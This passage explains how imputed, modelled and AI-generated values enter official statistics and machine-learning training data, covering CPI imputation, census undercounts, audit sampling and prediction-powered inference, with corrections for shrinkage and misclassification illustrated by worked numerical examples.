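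Some machine-learning datasets keep the flags that identify estimated values. *AI driven multi modal deep learning system for wheat disease detection* uses a FAOSTAT file of 48,246 records from 200 countries, with a column showing whether each value is official or estimated. A developer could use that column to leave estimated yields out of the test data, or to check whether the model scores better on them than on official ones. When the World Bank measured how much data countries were reporting, it similarly used the SDG codes to exclude values that an international organisation had modelled. Nobody seems to have counted how many training datasets keep such flags, or how many developers use them.

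Missing values can also turn into apparent facts. *Global gridded crop harvested area, production, yield, and monthly physical area data* updated a 2010 map of the world's crops to 2015 by multiplying each crop's figures by the change in its national total in FAOSTAT. Where FAOSTAT had a zero or no value for a crop, the researchers set the multiplier to 1, which left the crop's figures unchanged. This is a reasonable way to complete a map, but a model trained on the difference between the two years would learn that those crops had stayed the same, when nobody had reported on them.

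Open licences do little to prevent these losses. According to the World Bank's *Fostering AI-Readiness and Responsible Redistribution of Official Statistics* (2025), these licences let other organisations alter and republish official data without passing on the detailed documentation. For example, the website Worldometer describes its population figures as based on the latest UN estimates, though they are Worldometer's own projections from UN data. A developer who mistook them for UN figures would be training on the output of a second model.

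AI search tools add another step. In February 2025 the World Bank asked Google three times within 15 minutes for youth unemployment in Indonesia and Thailand and got three different answers. One gave 16.3 per cent for Indonesia and credited it to the World Bank, whose database had no such value. The Bank's own figure was 13.1 per cent, and its title identified it as a modelled estimate. AI search has changed a lot since then, so the test is weak evidence about current tools. The OECD also points out that a series can continue to circulate after its producer has revised or withdrawn it, a problem that better retrieval may not solve.

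### What a land-cover confidence score measures

Even a confidence score published with an estimate may not measure its accuracy. For Annual NLCD, USGS publishes the neural networks' probability for each pixel's category as a score from 1 to 100. USGS's *Annual NLCD Collection 1 Land Cover Confidence* defines the score as the confidence that the label "matches the training data", but does not mention that those data come from the older NLCD.

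A score of 95 for pasture therefore means the pixel looks very much like land the older map showed as pasture. If the older map consistently showed overgrown meadows as pasture, the networks can give such a meadow a score of 95 even though it is now shrubland. A researcher who kept only high-scoring pixels as labels would remove many doubtful ones but keep the older map's most consistent errors.

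Low scores still show where the images fit several categories about equally well. USGS or anyone else could test the high scores against the reference sample that interpreters labelled independently of the map. If the map were right on only 80 per cent of the plots with scores around 95, users would know that a score of 95 means about an 80 per cent chance that the label is right.

### Poverty maps with tested intervals

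In *Beyond Point Predictions*, Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026) included this kind of check in a satellite poverty map. Their labels came from Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS) of about 68,000 neighbourhoods in 38 African countries. Each label is a neighbourhood's average household score on a wealth index, which runs from 0 (none of the listed possessions) to 100 (all of them).

The model first predicts a range instead of a single score. From satellite images of a neighbourhood, it estimates the 5th and 95th percentiles for the true score, which form a 90 per cent interval. On neighbourhoods kept out of training, the intervals contained the surveyed score only 79.5 per cent of the time, so they missed about twice as often as they should have.

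The team corrected this with conformal prediction, a method that uses a separate set of surveyed neighbourhoods to measure how far the intervals miss. Suppose the model predicts a range of 20 to 40. If the survey found 43, the miss is 3, and if it found 38, the miss is −2, because 38 is 2 points inside the nearer limit. The team ranked all the misses and found the value that 90 per cent of them were at or below. If that value is 4, every interval becomes 4 points wider at each end, so 20 to 40 becomes 16 to 44.

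If a new neighbourhood comes from the same population as the surveyed ones, its miss is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the widened interval has a 90 per cent chance of containing its score. This is true however the model works. In the test, the widened intervals contained 90.0 per cent of the scores.

The intervals had a median width of 28.7 points. An interval of that width centred on the average score runs from 18 to 47 and includes about two-fifths of the neighbourhoods in the data. Yet the model's R² was 0.75, near the top of the range that Pettersson and colleagues found in eight recent papers. At that R², the typical error is half as large as the typical difference between a neighbourhood's score and the average. Other maps with a similar R² probably have errors of a similar size, whether or not they include intervals.

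Such errors matter when a government has to decide who gets aid. With the poverty line set at a score of 20, the model's single best predictions misclassified 20 per cent of the neighbourhoods below the line and 13 per cent of those above it. The team then calibrated the two kinds of error separately and limited each to 5 per cent. Under these limits, the method classified 69 per cent of neighbourhoods and left the rest undecided.

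In simulations for 17 countries, the team gave aid without a survey to neighbourhoods that were clearly poor and sent interviewers to those whose status was uncertain. On average, this delivered more aid to each eligible neighbourhood than either surveying everyone or sharing the money equally. The comparison with equal sharing is more informative, because the team set the total budget equal to the cost of surveying every neighbourhood, so a full survey would have left nothing for aid.

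The 90 per cent guarantee is an average over all neighbourhoods. If the intervals were right 95 per cent of the time in the four-fifths of neighbourhoods that are easy to predict, and 70 per cent of the time in the rest, the average would still be 90 per cent. The guarantee also no longer holds if conditions change or the model is used in a new region. Pettersson and colleagues recommend a small, recent survey in each region where a government uses the method. Such surveys will be harder to arrange now that the DHS programme has lost much of its funding.

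Calibrating on an earlier map instead would be cheap, but the guarantee would then apply to the map's values rather than to true wealth. In the earlier example, a model reproduces a published map with an R² of 0.9, but its R² against true wealth is only 0.675. If the errors follow a normal distribution, intervals that contain the map's value 90 per cent of the time would contain a village's true wealth only about 57 per cent of the time.

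## How statisticians audit imputed and modelled data

Statisticians have four main ways to audit how far an estimate is from the truth. From weakest to strongest, they flag the imputed values, hide known values to see whether the method recovers them, compare the estimates with a later census, or measure a fresh random sample. The weaker audits cost less because they need no new measurements, but they therefore miss any error that can't be detected from the existing data.

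### Flags and the union wage gap

A flag marks a value that nobody reported. It doesn't show whether the imputed value is close to the truth, but users can leave out the flagged values and see whether their results change. Research on US pay shows how far off the results can be when users keep the imputed values in.

The Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate, asks workers what they earn. In the early 2000s, about 30 per cent of workers in the data had imputed earnings. The Census Bureau assigned each of them the pay of a donor, a worker who had answered the question and matched them on characteristics such as age group and schooling. The Bureau did not match on union membership, so it assigned most union members who withheld their pay a non-member's pay.

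Suppose union members earn $24 an hour and otherwise similar non-members earn $20, a gap of 20 per cent. One worker in ten is a member, and 30 per cent of each group don't report their pay. The donors are a mixture of members and non-members, so imputed pay averages 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 24 = $20.40 in both groups. The averages in the data are then:

Members: 0.7 × 24 + 0.3 × 20.40 = $22.92

Non-members: 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 20.40 = $20.12

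The true gap of $4 has shrunk by 30 per cent to $2.80, and members appear to earn only 14 per cent more.

Hirsch and Schumacher (2004), in *Match bias in wage gap estimates due to earnings imputation*, derived the general rule that the gap shrinks by the share of members assigned a non-member's pay plus the share of non-members assigned a member's pay. In the example, these shares are 27 and 3 per cent. Their sum is roughly the share of workers with imputed earnings, regardless of how many workers belong to unions.

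The real figures are almost the same as in the example. Hirsch's *Reconsidering Union Wage Effects* (2003) estimated the union wage gap in the US private sector in 2001 at 0.13 log points (about 14 per cent) before correcting for this bias and 0.18 (about 20 per cent) after. The bias also distorts trends. If the true gap stays at 20 per cent while the imputed share rises from 15 to 30 per cent, the measured gap falls from 17 to 14 per cent. According to Hirsch, standard estimates overstated the decline in the union wage gap after the mid-1980s, partly because imputation had become more common.

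Imputation can also distort the effect of a characteristic when donors and non-respondents are matched on it only roughly. Bollinger and Hirsch found this for schooling and age in *Match Bias from Earnings Imputation in the Current Population Survey* (2006). Suppose the Census Bureau groups together workers with one, two or three years of college. A non-respondent with three years may be assigned the pay of a donor with one, so the extra years seem to have no effect on pay in the imputed records. Pay then jumps at the boundary with the next group.

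A model trained on all these records would learn the smaller union wage gap. It could also score well on other records from the same survey, because about 30 per cent of the test labels would have the same fault.

Dropping the imputed records removes most of this bias, provided that workers who withhold their pay earn about as much as similar workers who report it. Flags can't be used to check this or to find errors in the answers people did give. Hirsch assumed that the survey records union membership wrongly for 2 per cent of workers. If 80 workers in 1,000 are members, about 18 non-members are then recorded as members, and they make up nearly a fifth of all recorded members. Correcting for this as well raised the estimated gap to 0.24 log points, or about 27 per cent. This correction depends heavily on the assumed error rate, which is poorly known.

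### The share of imputed prices

Some agencies publish only the share of values they imputed, which is less useful than a flag on each value. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) does this for the consumer price index (CPI), the country's main measure of inflation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Price Index* (2025), the index uses roughly 100,000 prices of goods and services a month and about 8,000 rents.

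If BLS can't collect the price of milk at a shop in Denver, it prefers to impute the price from other milk prices in Denver. BLS's *Imputation* (2025) calls this home-cell imputation. If there are none, BLS can use different-cell imputation, which relies on milk prices in other areas or prices of related items in Denver. Apollo's *Significant increase in the share of alternate estimation in the CPI* (2025) gives this definition and credits it to BLS. Different-cell imputation is riskier because milk prices in another city may be moving differently.

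Its use rose from 9 per cent of imputed prices in February 2025 to 32 per cent in July and 36 per cent in August, according to BLS figures reported in Bloomberg Law's *BLS Leans More on Second-Best Option for Filling in CPI Blanks* (2025). BLS's *Imputation source for the commodities and services price survey, percent* (2026) gives 34 per cent for November 2025 and between 37 and 40 per cent for every month from December 2025 to October 2026.

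Cuts in data collection probably explain much of the rise. To match its workload to its resources, BLS stopped collecting prices in Lincoln and Provo in April 2025 and in Buffalo in June. It also suspended an average of about 15 per cent of the sample in the other 72 areas.

These percentages are shares of the imputed prices, not of all prices. If BLS imputed 15 per cent of all prices, for example, a different-cell share of 38 per cent would be less than 6 per cent of all prices. The published share is a good warning that the quality of imputation has changed, but it doesn't measure how much that change has affected inflation figures.

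### Hiding known values

An agency can measure that effect by hiding values it already has, imputing them and comparing the results. ONS did this when it replaced real Labour Force Survey answers with older ones from the same people. BLS's *More information on CPI collection reductions* (2025) describes a similar test of the decision to stop collecting prices in the three cities. BLS removed those cities from its data back to 2018 and recalculated annual inflation for each month from January 2019 to May 2025.

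The result matched the published national figure in 52 months, was a tenth of a point higher in 14 and was a tenth lower in 11, with no sign of a consistent bias. But the test covered only the three cities, not the 15 per cent cut elsewhere. BLS also did not measure the effect on local indexes or on the prices of particular items, so a researcher who trains a model on local inflation can't rely on the national result.

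As with the ONS test, hiding known answers and imputing them doesn't show how well a method works for people who refuse to answer. Suppose 800 of 1,000 households report their spending, which averages $10 a day per person, while the other 200 refuse and spend an average of $12. An office hides some of the 800 answers, imputes them and finds that its method is right on average. It then imputes an average of $10 for the households that refused and publishes an overall average of $10, although the true average is $10.40.

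The hidden values must also be measurements, not another model's estimates.

### The month without prices

BLS collected no survey data for October 2025 because of a partial government shutdown that lasted from 1 October to 12 November. Under the rules described in BLS's *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index*, the agency imputes a missing price from similar items in the same month. If there are none, it carries forward the last known price. With no October survey prices to impute from, BLS had to carry prices forward for the whole survey.

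For most goods and services, the effect was brief. BLS copied September's prices into October and compared November's prices with the copies, so the November index included two months of price changes. Rents took much longer to correct. BLS divides its sample of rented homes into six panels and surveys each panel twice a year, six months apart. The October panel had last reported its rents in April, so BLS copied those. It calculates the monthly change in rents as

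(current rent ÷ rent six months earlier)^(1/6)

If rents rise by 0.25 per cent a month, they rise by about 1.5 per cent over six months, and the formula correctly gives 0.25 per cent a month. With April's rents copied into October, it gives zero. When interviewers return to the panel the next April, the formula compares the new rents with the copied ones, which are a year old. It spreads twelve months of increases over six and gives a monthly rise of 0.5 per cent. The actual figures followed this pattern. Rents rose by 0.2 per cent in March 2026 and 0.5 per cent in April, according to BLS's *Consumer Price Index News Release* (2026).

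Mark Bowman and Craig Brown of BLS recalculated the rent indexes with several alternatives to the copied rents. One assumed that rents changed in October as they did in November, and another used the October panel's trend since 2021. The table compares the published annual changes with the range of results from these alternatives. Owners' equivalent rent is BLS's estimate of what homeowners would pay to rent their own homes.

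| Annual change to | Rent, published | Rent, alternatives | Owners' equivalent rent, published | Owners' equivalent rent, alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 2.96% | 3.21–3.50% | 3.35% | 3.63–3.96% |
| March 2026 | 2.56% | 2.81–3.11% | 3.09% | 3.37–3.69% |
| April 2026 | 2.79% | 2.79–2.81% | 3.29% | 3.28–3.29% |

The two rent indexes made up about a third of the CPI. If the alternatives are realistic, the copied rents made overall annual inflation look 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points too low from November to March.

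With the new rents in April, all the versions of the index converged again, as BLS had predicted. This confirmed that the level of the index was right again, but it couldn't show which alternative was best for October, because nobody collected that panel's rents that month.

BLS knew that carrying rents forward would probably understate inflation, since rents were rising. It kept to its written rules partly because a last-minute change might have looked like manipulation. A new method would also have needed new software, testing and a public comment period, which would have delayed the November figures. These are good reasons for an agency to follow its rules in a crisis and to adopt better rules beforehand. BLS says it may consider changing its rules.

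The error will affect annual inflation again, however. Prakken (2026), in *Lingering Hiccups in Shelter Cost Inflation*, points out that the index was too low from October 2025 to March 2026, so any increase measured from one of those months will be too large. Annual changes in housing costs were therefore too low until March 2026 and correct from April to September. They will be too high from November 2026 to March 2027. For October 2026, BLS's *Consumer Price Index Summary* (2026) gives no annual change in most prices, because there was no October 2025 index to compare with. The first overall annual figure that is too high will be November 2026's, due on 10 December.

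BLS treats the main index as final once it is published, so the low rent levels will remain in the series. Its tables show a dash for October 2025, but the rent levels for the next five months were also too low. A forecasting model trained on the series could learn that US rents jumped in April 2026, when the apparent jump came from interviewers returning to a panel they had missed.

BLS also had to fill the gap for its own seasonal adjustment model, which estimates and removes seasonal patterns in prices and needs a continuous series. BLS used the geometric mean of the September and November indexes as the October value. The 2025 seasonal factors depend slightly on that imputed value, and BLS also applies them to 2026 prices. This is a small, well-documented case of an imputed value being used to fit a later model.

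The shutdown also interrupted the survey of household spending that BLS uses to set the weights in the index. Because one part of that survey asks people to recall several months of spending, the gap extends beyond the weeks of the shutdown. BLS expects that part to have about a third fewer reported expenditures for July and October 2025, and two-thirds fewer for August and September.

### Comparing estimates with a later census

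A census can measure places that previously had only model estimates, so it can reveal errors that no test on the existing data would find. One of the most thorough audits of this kind was the National Research Council's review of SAIPE, the US county poverty estimates. In 1994 Congress decided that updated estimates should guide federal aid to schools and asked the Council, part of the US National Academies, to assess them.

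The Council's panel compared the model's estimates of child poverty in 1989 with the 1990 census, which had asked roughly one in six households for their 1989 income. It also looked for types of county, such as small or fast-growing ones, where the model's estimates were consistently too high or too low. For the 1997–98 school year, the panel recommended averaging the first county estimates, for 1993, with the older census figures. After the Census Bureau revised the model, the panel accepted the new county estimates on their own. It found much larger errors in the estimates for school districts.

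The census figures had errors too, partly because a sample of one household in six may include only a few hundred households in a small county. The census also asked about income differently from the survey that supplied the model's labels, so some disagreement would have remained even if both had been accurate.

Nobody can repeat this audit with a recent census, because the US census stopped collecting income after 2000. The American Community Survey now collects it instead, but the current SAIPE model uses the survey's yearly results as its labels, so comparing the two would test how well the model fits its own labels.

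A census also has to be reasonably complete to settle a disagreement, and Papua New Guinea's may not have been.

### Checking a census with a second count

The US Census Bureau measures its undercount with a Post-Enumeration Survey. Interviewers visit a random sample of small areas, list the homes there without using the census's records, and ask who lived in each home on census day. Analysts then try to match those people to the census. In its simplest form, the calculation is

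estimated population = census count × survey count ÷ people found in both

If the census counted 900 people in an area and the survey found 500, of whom 450 were also in the census, the census seems to have counted 90 per cent of residents, so the estimated population is 900 × 500 ÷ 450 = 1,000. The real calculation also removes people whom the census counted twice or in the wrong place.

This method detects people the census missed, which re-examining census records can't do. But it assumes that people missed by the census are no more likely than others to be missed by the survey. People who avoid officials may avoid both, and if they do, the estimate will be too low.

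The survey's published results also count whole-person imputations, people the census included without collecting any of their characteristics. The Census Bureau may have known only that a home was occupied, or how many people lived there, and imputed the rest. The 2020 census included 10.9 million such people, or 3.4 per cent of the household population, up from 6 million in 2010. Analysts can't match them to people in the survey because their records contain no real names or ages.

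The Census Bureau estimated that the 2020 census omitted 18.8 million people and wrongly included 7.2 million, most of them duplicates. The wrong inclusions and the whole-person imputations almost offset the omissions, leaving a net undercount of 0.24 per cent, too small to distinguish from zero. Many of the imputed records probably represent real people whom the Bureau counted as omitted.

The census undercounted Black residents by about 3.3 per cent and Hispanic residents by 5 per cent, while it overcounted non-Hispanic white residents by 1.6 per cent. These errors mostly cancelled out in the national total, so a model trained on that total would have a very accurate label, but one trained on the ethnic make-up of neighbourhoods would learn the errors. The survey's sample is too small to measure the errors in each neighbourhood.

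### Audit sampling

The same idea works for any set of predictions. *Audit sampling inference for official survey statistics*, a paper presented at a statistics conference, describes a random sample whose purpose is to measure an estimate's error instead of producing a new estimate. For example, an office has predicted the yield of 10,000 fields, draws 100 of them at random and harvests a plot in each. The estimated bias is then

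average of (prediction − measured yield) over the 100 fields

Suppose the predictions for the 100 sampled fields are 200 kilograms per hectare too high on average, and the errors have a standard deviation of 600. The standard error of the estimated bias is 600 ÷ √100 = 60 kilograms per hectare, so the model's predictions are almost certainly too high on average. The calculation works even for a badly wrong model because it relies on the random choice of fields, not on the model's assumptions. The 8,360 plots used to check the National Land Cover Database serve a similar purpose.

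An overall result can hide local errors. If only five of the 100 fields are in the hills, the standard error for hill fields is about 270 kilograms, and a bias of 200 kilograms there could easily go unnoticed. An office that needs accurate estimates for the hills has to sample more fields there. The audit also depends on good measurements, and it will be wrong if farmers steer inspectors away from their worst fields.

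Offices often can't afford separate samples for training and auditing, so the paper proposes training the model on part of the sample and auditing it on the rest. This leaves fewer observations for each task, so the researchers recover some of the lost precision with Rao–Blackwellisation, which in effect averages the results over many possible splits of the sample. In their simulations with synthetic and survey data, the audit gave useful measures of accuracy even when the model was badly specified.

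Audit sampling is the strongest of the four audits because it doesn't require the missing values to resemble the known ones or an office to wait for a census. It is still uncommon for published poverty and population maps, mainly because new fieldwork is expensive.

### Human-coded samples for machine coding

Statistical offices already have much of what they need to audit machine coding of survey text. Respondents describe their jobs in their own words, and the office must assign each description one of hundreds of occupation codes. The code then enters official tables as though the respondent had chosen it.

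Gerard (2026) reports in *Federal Statistics Enters the Age of AI*, an account of a meeting on the subject, that the US Census Bureau has moved from older automatic coders to systems based on large language models. In 2012 software coded about 30 per cent of cases and clerks coded the rest. With the language models, about 500,000 fewer cases a year go to clerks. Lynda Laughlin, who heads the bureau's industry and occupation statistics branch, said that agencies need to know where coding errors concentrate, how they affect published figures and when people still have to review the codes.

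Offices usually accept a model's code when its confidence is high enough and send the other cases to human coders. They also keep expert-coded samples for checking the model. Those samples need to resemble the text the model will receive. In Census Bureau research, a language model agreed with expert coding for 81 per cent of job descriptions from a household survey. When it had only the job titles that the same kinds of people write on their tax returns, agreement fell to 42 per cent.

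The way an office chooses cases for human coding matters a great deal if it later retrains the model. Suppose the model codes people who deliver meals by bicycle as postal workers, with such high confidence that no clerk sees these cases. If the office adds the model's codes to the training data, the next model gets thousands more examples of the same mistake. If it adds only the clerks' codes, it doesn't reinforce the mistake, but it doesn't correct it either, because those codes come mostly from descriptions that the model coded with low confidence.

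Experts would find the mistake if they recoded a random sample of the cases that the machine had coded confidently. With a sample of 2,000 and an error rate of 6 per cent, the estimated error rate would be accurate to within about 1 percentage point. The office could then calculate how the errors affect its tables and use the experts' codes as new training labels.

In this account, Gerard stresses validation and human review but does not discuss whether agencies may retrain a model on its own codes. This omission matters because retraining on machine-coded records would feed the model's output back into its training data within a single office, where outside researchers might not be able to see it.

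### Rules for training data

Quality rules for official statistics are beginning to cover machine learning, and Germany's are among the firmest. According to Dumpert (2025), in *On the Interplay of Legal Requirements, Quality Aspects and Ethical Risks*, German official statistics that use machine learning must meet six quality dimensions: accuracy, robustness, explainability, reproducibility, timeliness and punctuality, and cost-effectiveness. Individual projects must also follow binding guidelines, which require them, for example, to document the method and the reasons for choosing it.

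Dumpert, who works at Germany's statistical office, argues that existing law and quality rules are enough to deal with most of the ethical risks of machine learning, including biases that a model picks up from its training data and amplifies. The rules require accurate results for each relevant group, but none of their six dimensions covers where the labels came from. An office could document its method fully, reproduce its results exactly and report high accuracy while using labels that an earlier model had produced.

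In *Leveraging Machine Learning for Official Statistics* (2024), Puts, Salgado and Daas, statisticians from the Dutch and Spanish statistical offices, adapt a long-established list of survey errors to machine learning. They treat the training data as a sample that may not represent the population and the labels as measurements that may be wrong. They argue that most of these errors will bias the model's results on new data. A modelled label fits easily into this scheme as a measurement with an error, which should prompt an office to ask how large the error is and whether other labels share it.

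Survey methodologists have proposed that quality reports record the provenance, coverage and likely biases of training data. A statistical office would state who assigned the labels and how, and which groups the data leave out. If it uses a commercial model whose training data are secret, it would say what it doesn't know. The methodologists also want offices to keep old versions of their models, so that someone can later reproduce a published figure. Offices would check accuracy in every production cycle, because a model can become less accurate after it is introduced.

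These rules and proposals would make modelled labels easier to find, but none of them appears to require an office to say whether a model produced its labels. *Datasheets for Datasets*, a machine-learning template that Timnit Gebru and colleagues published in 2021, comes very close by asking whether the data were directly observed, reported by people or inferred from other data (as when a model guesses someone's age). For reported or inferred data, it also asks how anyone checked them. The template is voluntary and, like the GATHER standard for health estimates, doesn't flag each value.

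## Correcting estimates with directly measured samples

A statistical office can use an audit sample to measure a model's average prediction error and remove that error from its estimate. Survey statisticians have done this since the 1970s with a formula called the difference estimator. Machine-learning researchers now use the same formula under the name prediction-powered inference.

### Predictions plus their average error

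Take a country with 10,000 villages, where a model has predicted the poverty rate in each one. The predictions average 30 per cent. Interviewers then survey a random 200 villages and find rates that are on average 4 points higher than the model predicted there. The office adds the two figures:

estimate = average prediction in all villages + average of (measured rate − prediction) in the surveyed villages = 30 + 4 = 34 per cent

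The office knows the average prediction exactly, so all the sampling error is in the 4. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, gives its variance as

(1 − n/N) × S² ÷ n

Here n is the number of surveyed villages, N is the number of all villages, and S is the standard deviation of the model's errors. If S is 15 points, the 95 per cent interval is 34 plus or minus about 2 points. If the village rates have a standard deviation of 25 points, the survey alone has a margin of about 3.4 points, and it would have to cover about 540 villages to reduce that to about 2 points.

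*Direct domain estimation via regression-tree-assisted estimators in the production of official statistics* (Ferreira, 2026) points out that the corrected estimate is right on average however bad the model is, provided that the predictions don't depend on the sample. If a model predicted zero poverty everywhere, its average error would equal the survey average. Adding that error back to the prediction would give the survey result, which the office would then publish.

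*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities. Its method needed trusted labels for 21 parcels of land to show that the Amazon had lost forest between 2000 and 2015, compared with 35 without the predictions. The reduction was proportionally smaller in a health insurance example, from 6,653 records to 5,569. In every application, treating the predictions as measurements would have produced an interval that missed the true value. *Do We Really Even Need Data?* (2025) warns that this practice can reverse the apparent relationship between two variables.

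Poor predictions can make the interval wider than the survey's alone. If the predictions in the example had a standard deviation of 15 points and were unrelated to the true rates, the errors would have a standard deviation of about 29 points, and the margin would be 4 points instead of 3.4. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the predictions less weight when they correlate weakly with the measurements.

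The correction fixes the national average but not the estimate for each village. Suppose the predictions are 16 points too low in forest villages, which are a fifth of the total, and 1 point too low elsewhere. The average error is 4 points, but adding 4 everywhere leaves the forest villages 12 points too low and the others 3 points too high. The estimated gap between the two groups is still wrong by 15 points. Mozer shows that surveying more villages doesn't reduce this kind of bias.

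The office must calculate a separate correction for each group. With about 40 forest villages in the sample and a standard deviation of 14 points in their errors, the margin of error for the forest is about 4.3 points. Mozer recommends an old rule from survey design, measuring more units where the errors vary most. Ferreira adds that a model fitted to a whole country may make the estimate for one region hardly more precise than the survey alone. A model fitted to the region can help much more, but it needs enough interviews there.

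### When a model supplied the measurements

Suppose instead that nobody visited the 200 villages, and that their "measured" rates come from an older published map, which is also 4 points too low. Researchers trained the new model on that map, and its predictions differ from the map's values by zero on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The formula then gives 30 per cent, plus or minus 0.7 points. The true rate of 34 per cent is far outside that interval. Using 2,000 of the map's values would narrow the margin to 0.2 points but wouldn't correct the estimate. The adaptive weighting in *PPI++* wouldn't help either, because it would give the predictions almost full weight for matching the map so closely.

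Real measurements can also give a falsely narrow interval if the model has already trained on them. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, using a model that predicted house prices from satellite images. When they used the same houses to train the model and to correct its estimates, its errors on those houses were unrealistically small, so the intervals contained the true value less often than they should have. The researchers also tested cases where the chance that a value was missing depended on the value itself, as when poorer families are more likely to refuse an interview. In those cases, every method gave biased results, including the one that used only real measurements.

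*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) proposes a correction that needs no direct measurements. It combines three or more imperfect classifications of the same items and infers the accuracy of each from how often they agree. For example, three maps might label villages as poor or not poor, each with an accuracy of 80 per cent for both kinds of village. If their mistakes are unrelated, any two maps agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent of villages, and an analyst can calculate the 80 per cent accuracy from that rate. If the later maps copied the first and any two agree on 98 per cent of villages, the same calculation gives an accuracy of 99 per cent, although the true figure is still about 80 per cent.

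The method allows for shared mistakes if observable features of the items explain them, and Egami and Shin provide tests of this assumption. The assumption would probably fail for models trained on each other's output, unless those features captured everything the models had in common.

### Undoing shrinkage in a wealth map

Measured samples can also correct shrinkage. In *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025) aim to make a single satellite wealth map that many teams could use to study the effects of aid, an approach they call "one map, many trials". They trained and tested their model on about 69,000 African neighbourhoods from the DHS, each with a wealth score from 0 to 100.

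The model's R² was between 0.74 and 0.76, and the slope of its predictions against the survey scores averaged 0.79. When one neighbourhood is 10 points richer than another, the model therefore predicts a difference of only about 8 points on average. If an aid project raised wealth by 10 points, the map would show a rise of about 8.

One remedy, a training method by Ratledge and colleagues, divides neighbourhoods into fifths by wealth and adds a penalty for the fifth with the largest average error. This raised the slope to 0.99, but R² fell to 0.67–0.70.

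Pettersson and colleagues instead corrected the finished predictions in two ways, neither of which needs new surveys. Their linear correction assumes that, on average,

prediction = k × true score + m

On average, a neighbourhood's predicted wealth score was k times its true score plus m. The researchers estimated k and m from surveyed neighbourhoods that they had kept out of training, then subtracted m from each prediction and divided by k. If k is 0.79 and both true and predicted scores average 30, m is 6.3. Neighbourhoods with a true score of 10 then get an average prediction of 14.2, which the correction turns back into 10.

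Dividing by k also magnifies the model's random errors. In the idealised case where the model predicts the conditional mean with an R² of 0.75, the division raises the average squared error for a single village by a third. The corrected map is therefore less accurate for looking up one village, although it is better for comparing groups.

Their other correction, named after the statistician Tweedie, moves each prediction away from the values where most predictions cluster:

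corrected score = prediction − σ² × slope of the logarithm of the predictions' density

Here σ² is the variance of the model's errors. If the predictions follow a normal distribution, this correction is the same as the linear one, but it can also adapt to a lopsided distribution. The formula in the paper has a plus sign, which by itself would pull the predictions further towards the middle. In the paper's results, they move outwards, so the plus sign seems to be a mistake.

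The team tested the corrections in a simulation with known effects, and then on real projects financed by the World Bank or China. For 29 combinations of funder and sector, such as Chinese health projects, it compared surveyed wealth in districts with a project to surveyed wealth elsewhere, 3 to 8 years later. It then repeated each comparison using predictions for the same neighbourhoods. In the table, a slope of 1 means the predictions recovered the full difference. The paper calls the figures for aid projects correlations, but they appear to be slopes.

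| Method | Slope, simulation | Average error, simulation | Slope, aid projects | Average error, aid projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.535 | 0.48 | 0.958 | 0.69 |
| Tweedie's correction | 0.995 | 0.04 | 0.998 | 0.57 |
| Prediction-powered inference, 10% fresh labels | 0.985 | 0.19 | 0.981 | 0.73 |

The linear correction did almost as well as Tweedie's in the simulation. With more fresh labels, prediction-powered inference became the most accurate method on the aid projects.

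The case for correcting is strong in the simulation but weaker for the aid projects, because the uncorrected map already recovered about 96 per cent of the differences between them. Those differences were as large as 27 points and probably reflect where funders placed their projects more than what the projects achieved. Rich and poor districts are easy to tell apart in satellite images. A project that raised incomes without changing how a village looks from above would be much harder to detect, and neither correction could recover an effect that the images don't show. Pettersson and colleagues warn that their methods correct only shrinkage, not other biases.

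Both corrections also rely on old survey data for k or σ². If those data came from an earlier map, the correction would remove only the shrinkage the new model had added. In the earlier example of chained models, the first map has an R² of 0.75 and the second model reproduces it with an R² of 0.9. Calibrating the second model against the first map gives a k of 0.9. Dividing by 0.9 raises the slope against true wealth from 0.675 to 0.75, the first map's slope. A project that raised wealth by 10 points would then seem to have raised it by 7.5, and the researcher would believe the shrinkage was gone. If both models used the same covariates, k would be 1 and the correction would change nothing.

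### Correcting counts of misclassified units

Other official figures count units that a program has sorted into categories, and a program that classifies nearly every unit correctly can still produce a wrong total. *Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms* (Meertens, Diks and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of software that looks for solar panels in aerial photographs. Suppose 10 per cent of houses have panels, and the software detects 90 per cent of these but also reports panels on 5 per cent of the other houses. It classifies 94.5 per cent of all houses correctly, yet it reports panels on 0.9 × 10 + 0.05 × 90 = 13.5 per cent of them.

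An office can correct the total if people check a random sample of houses by hand. The misclassification estimator uses the software's detection and false alarm rates:

true share = (reported share − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate) = (13.5 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5) = 10 per cent

The calibration estimator uses the share of houses in each reported group that actually have panels. In this example, panels are present on two-thirds of the houses where the software reports them and on 1.2 per cent of the rest. These shares also give a total of 10 per cent. As long as the sample represents the current population, this estimator has the smaller average squared error.

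The two estimators give different results when the population changes. If the true share rises to 20 per cent, the software reports 22 per cent. The misclassification estimator gives (22 − 5) ÷ 85 = 20 per cent, which is correct. The calibration estimator gives only 15.6 per cent, because it still applies proportions from when panels were rare. Meertens and colleagues prove that a larger sample from the old population doesn't reduce this error. Even if the software classified 95 per cent of the houses in each group correctly, the calibration estimator would miss at least 19 per cent of any change.

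They therefore prefer the misclassification estimator for a changing population, unless the software is inaccurate or the change is very small. This estimator assumes the detection and false alarm rates stay the same, which might not be true if new panels looked different from old ones.

Land cover estimates have the same problem. If an agency applied the calibration estimator to a new map using plots that interpreters had labelled ten years earlier, it would underestimate how much pasture had since become shrubland.

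Meertens (2021) concludes in the thesis *Misclassification bias in statistical learning* that statistical offices can use classifiers if they correct the resulting misclassification bias, which requires a test set with the true categories. If the test set's categories came from an earlier model instead, a new model that reproduced that model's classifications would seem to need almost no correction.

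### Rules for modelled values

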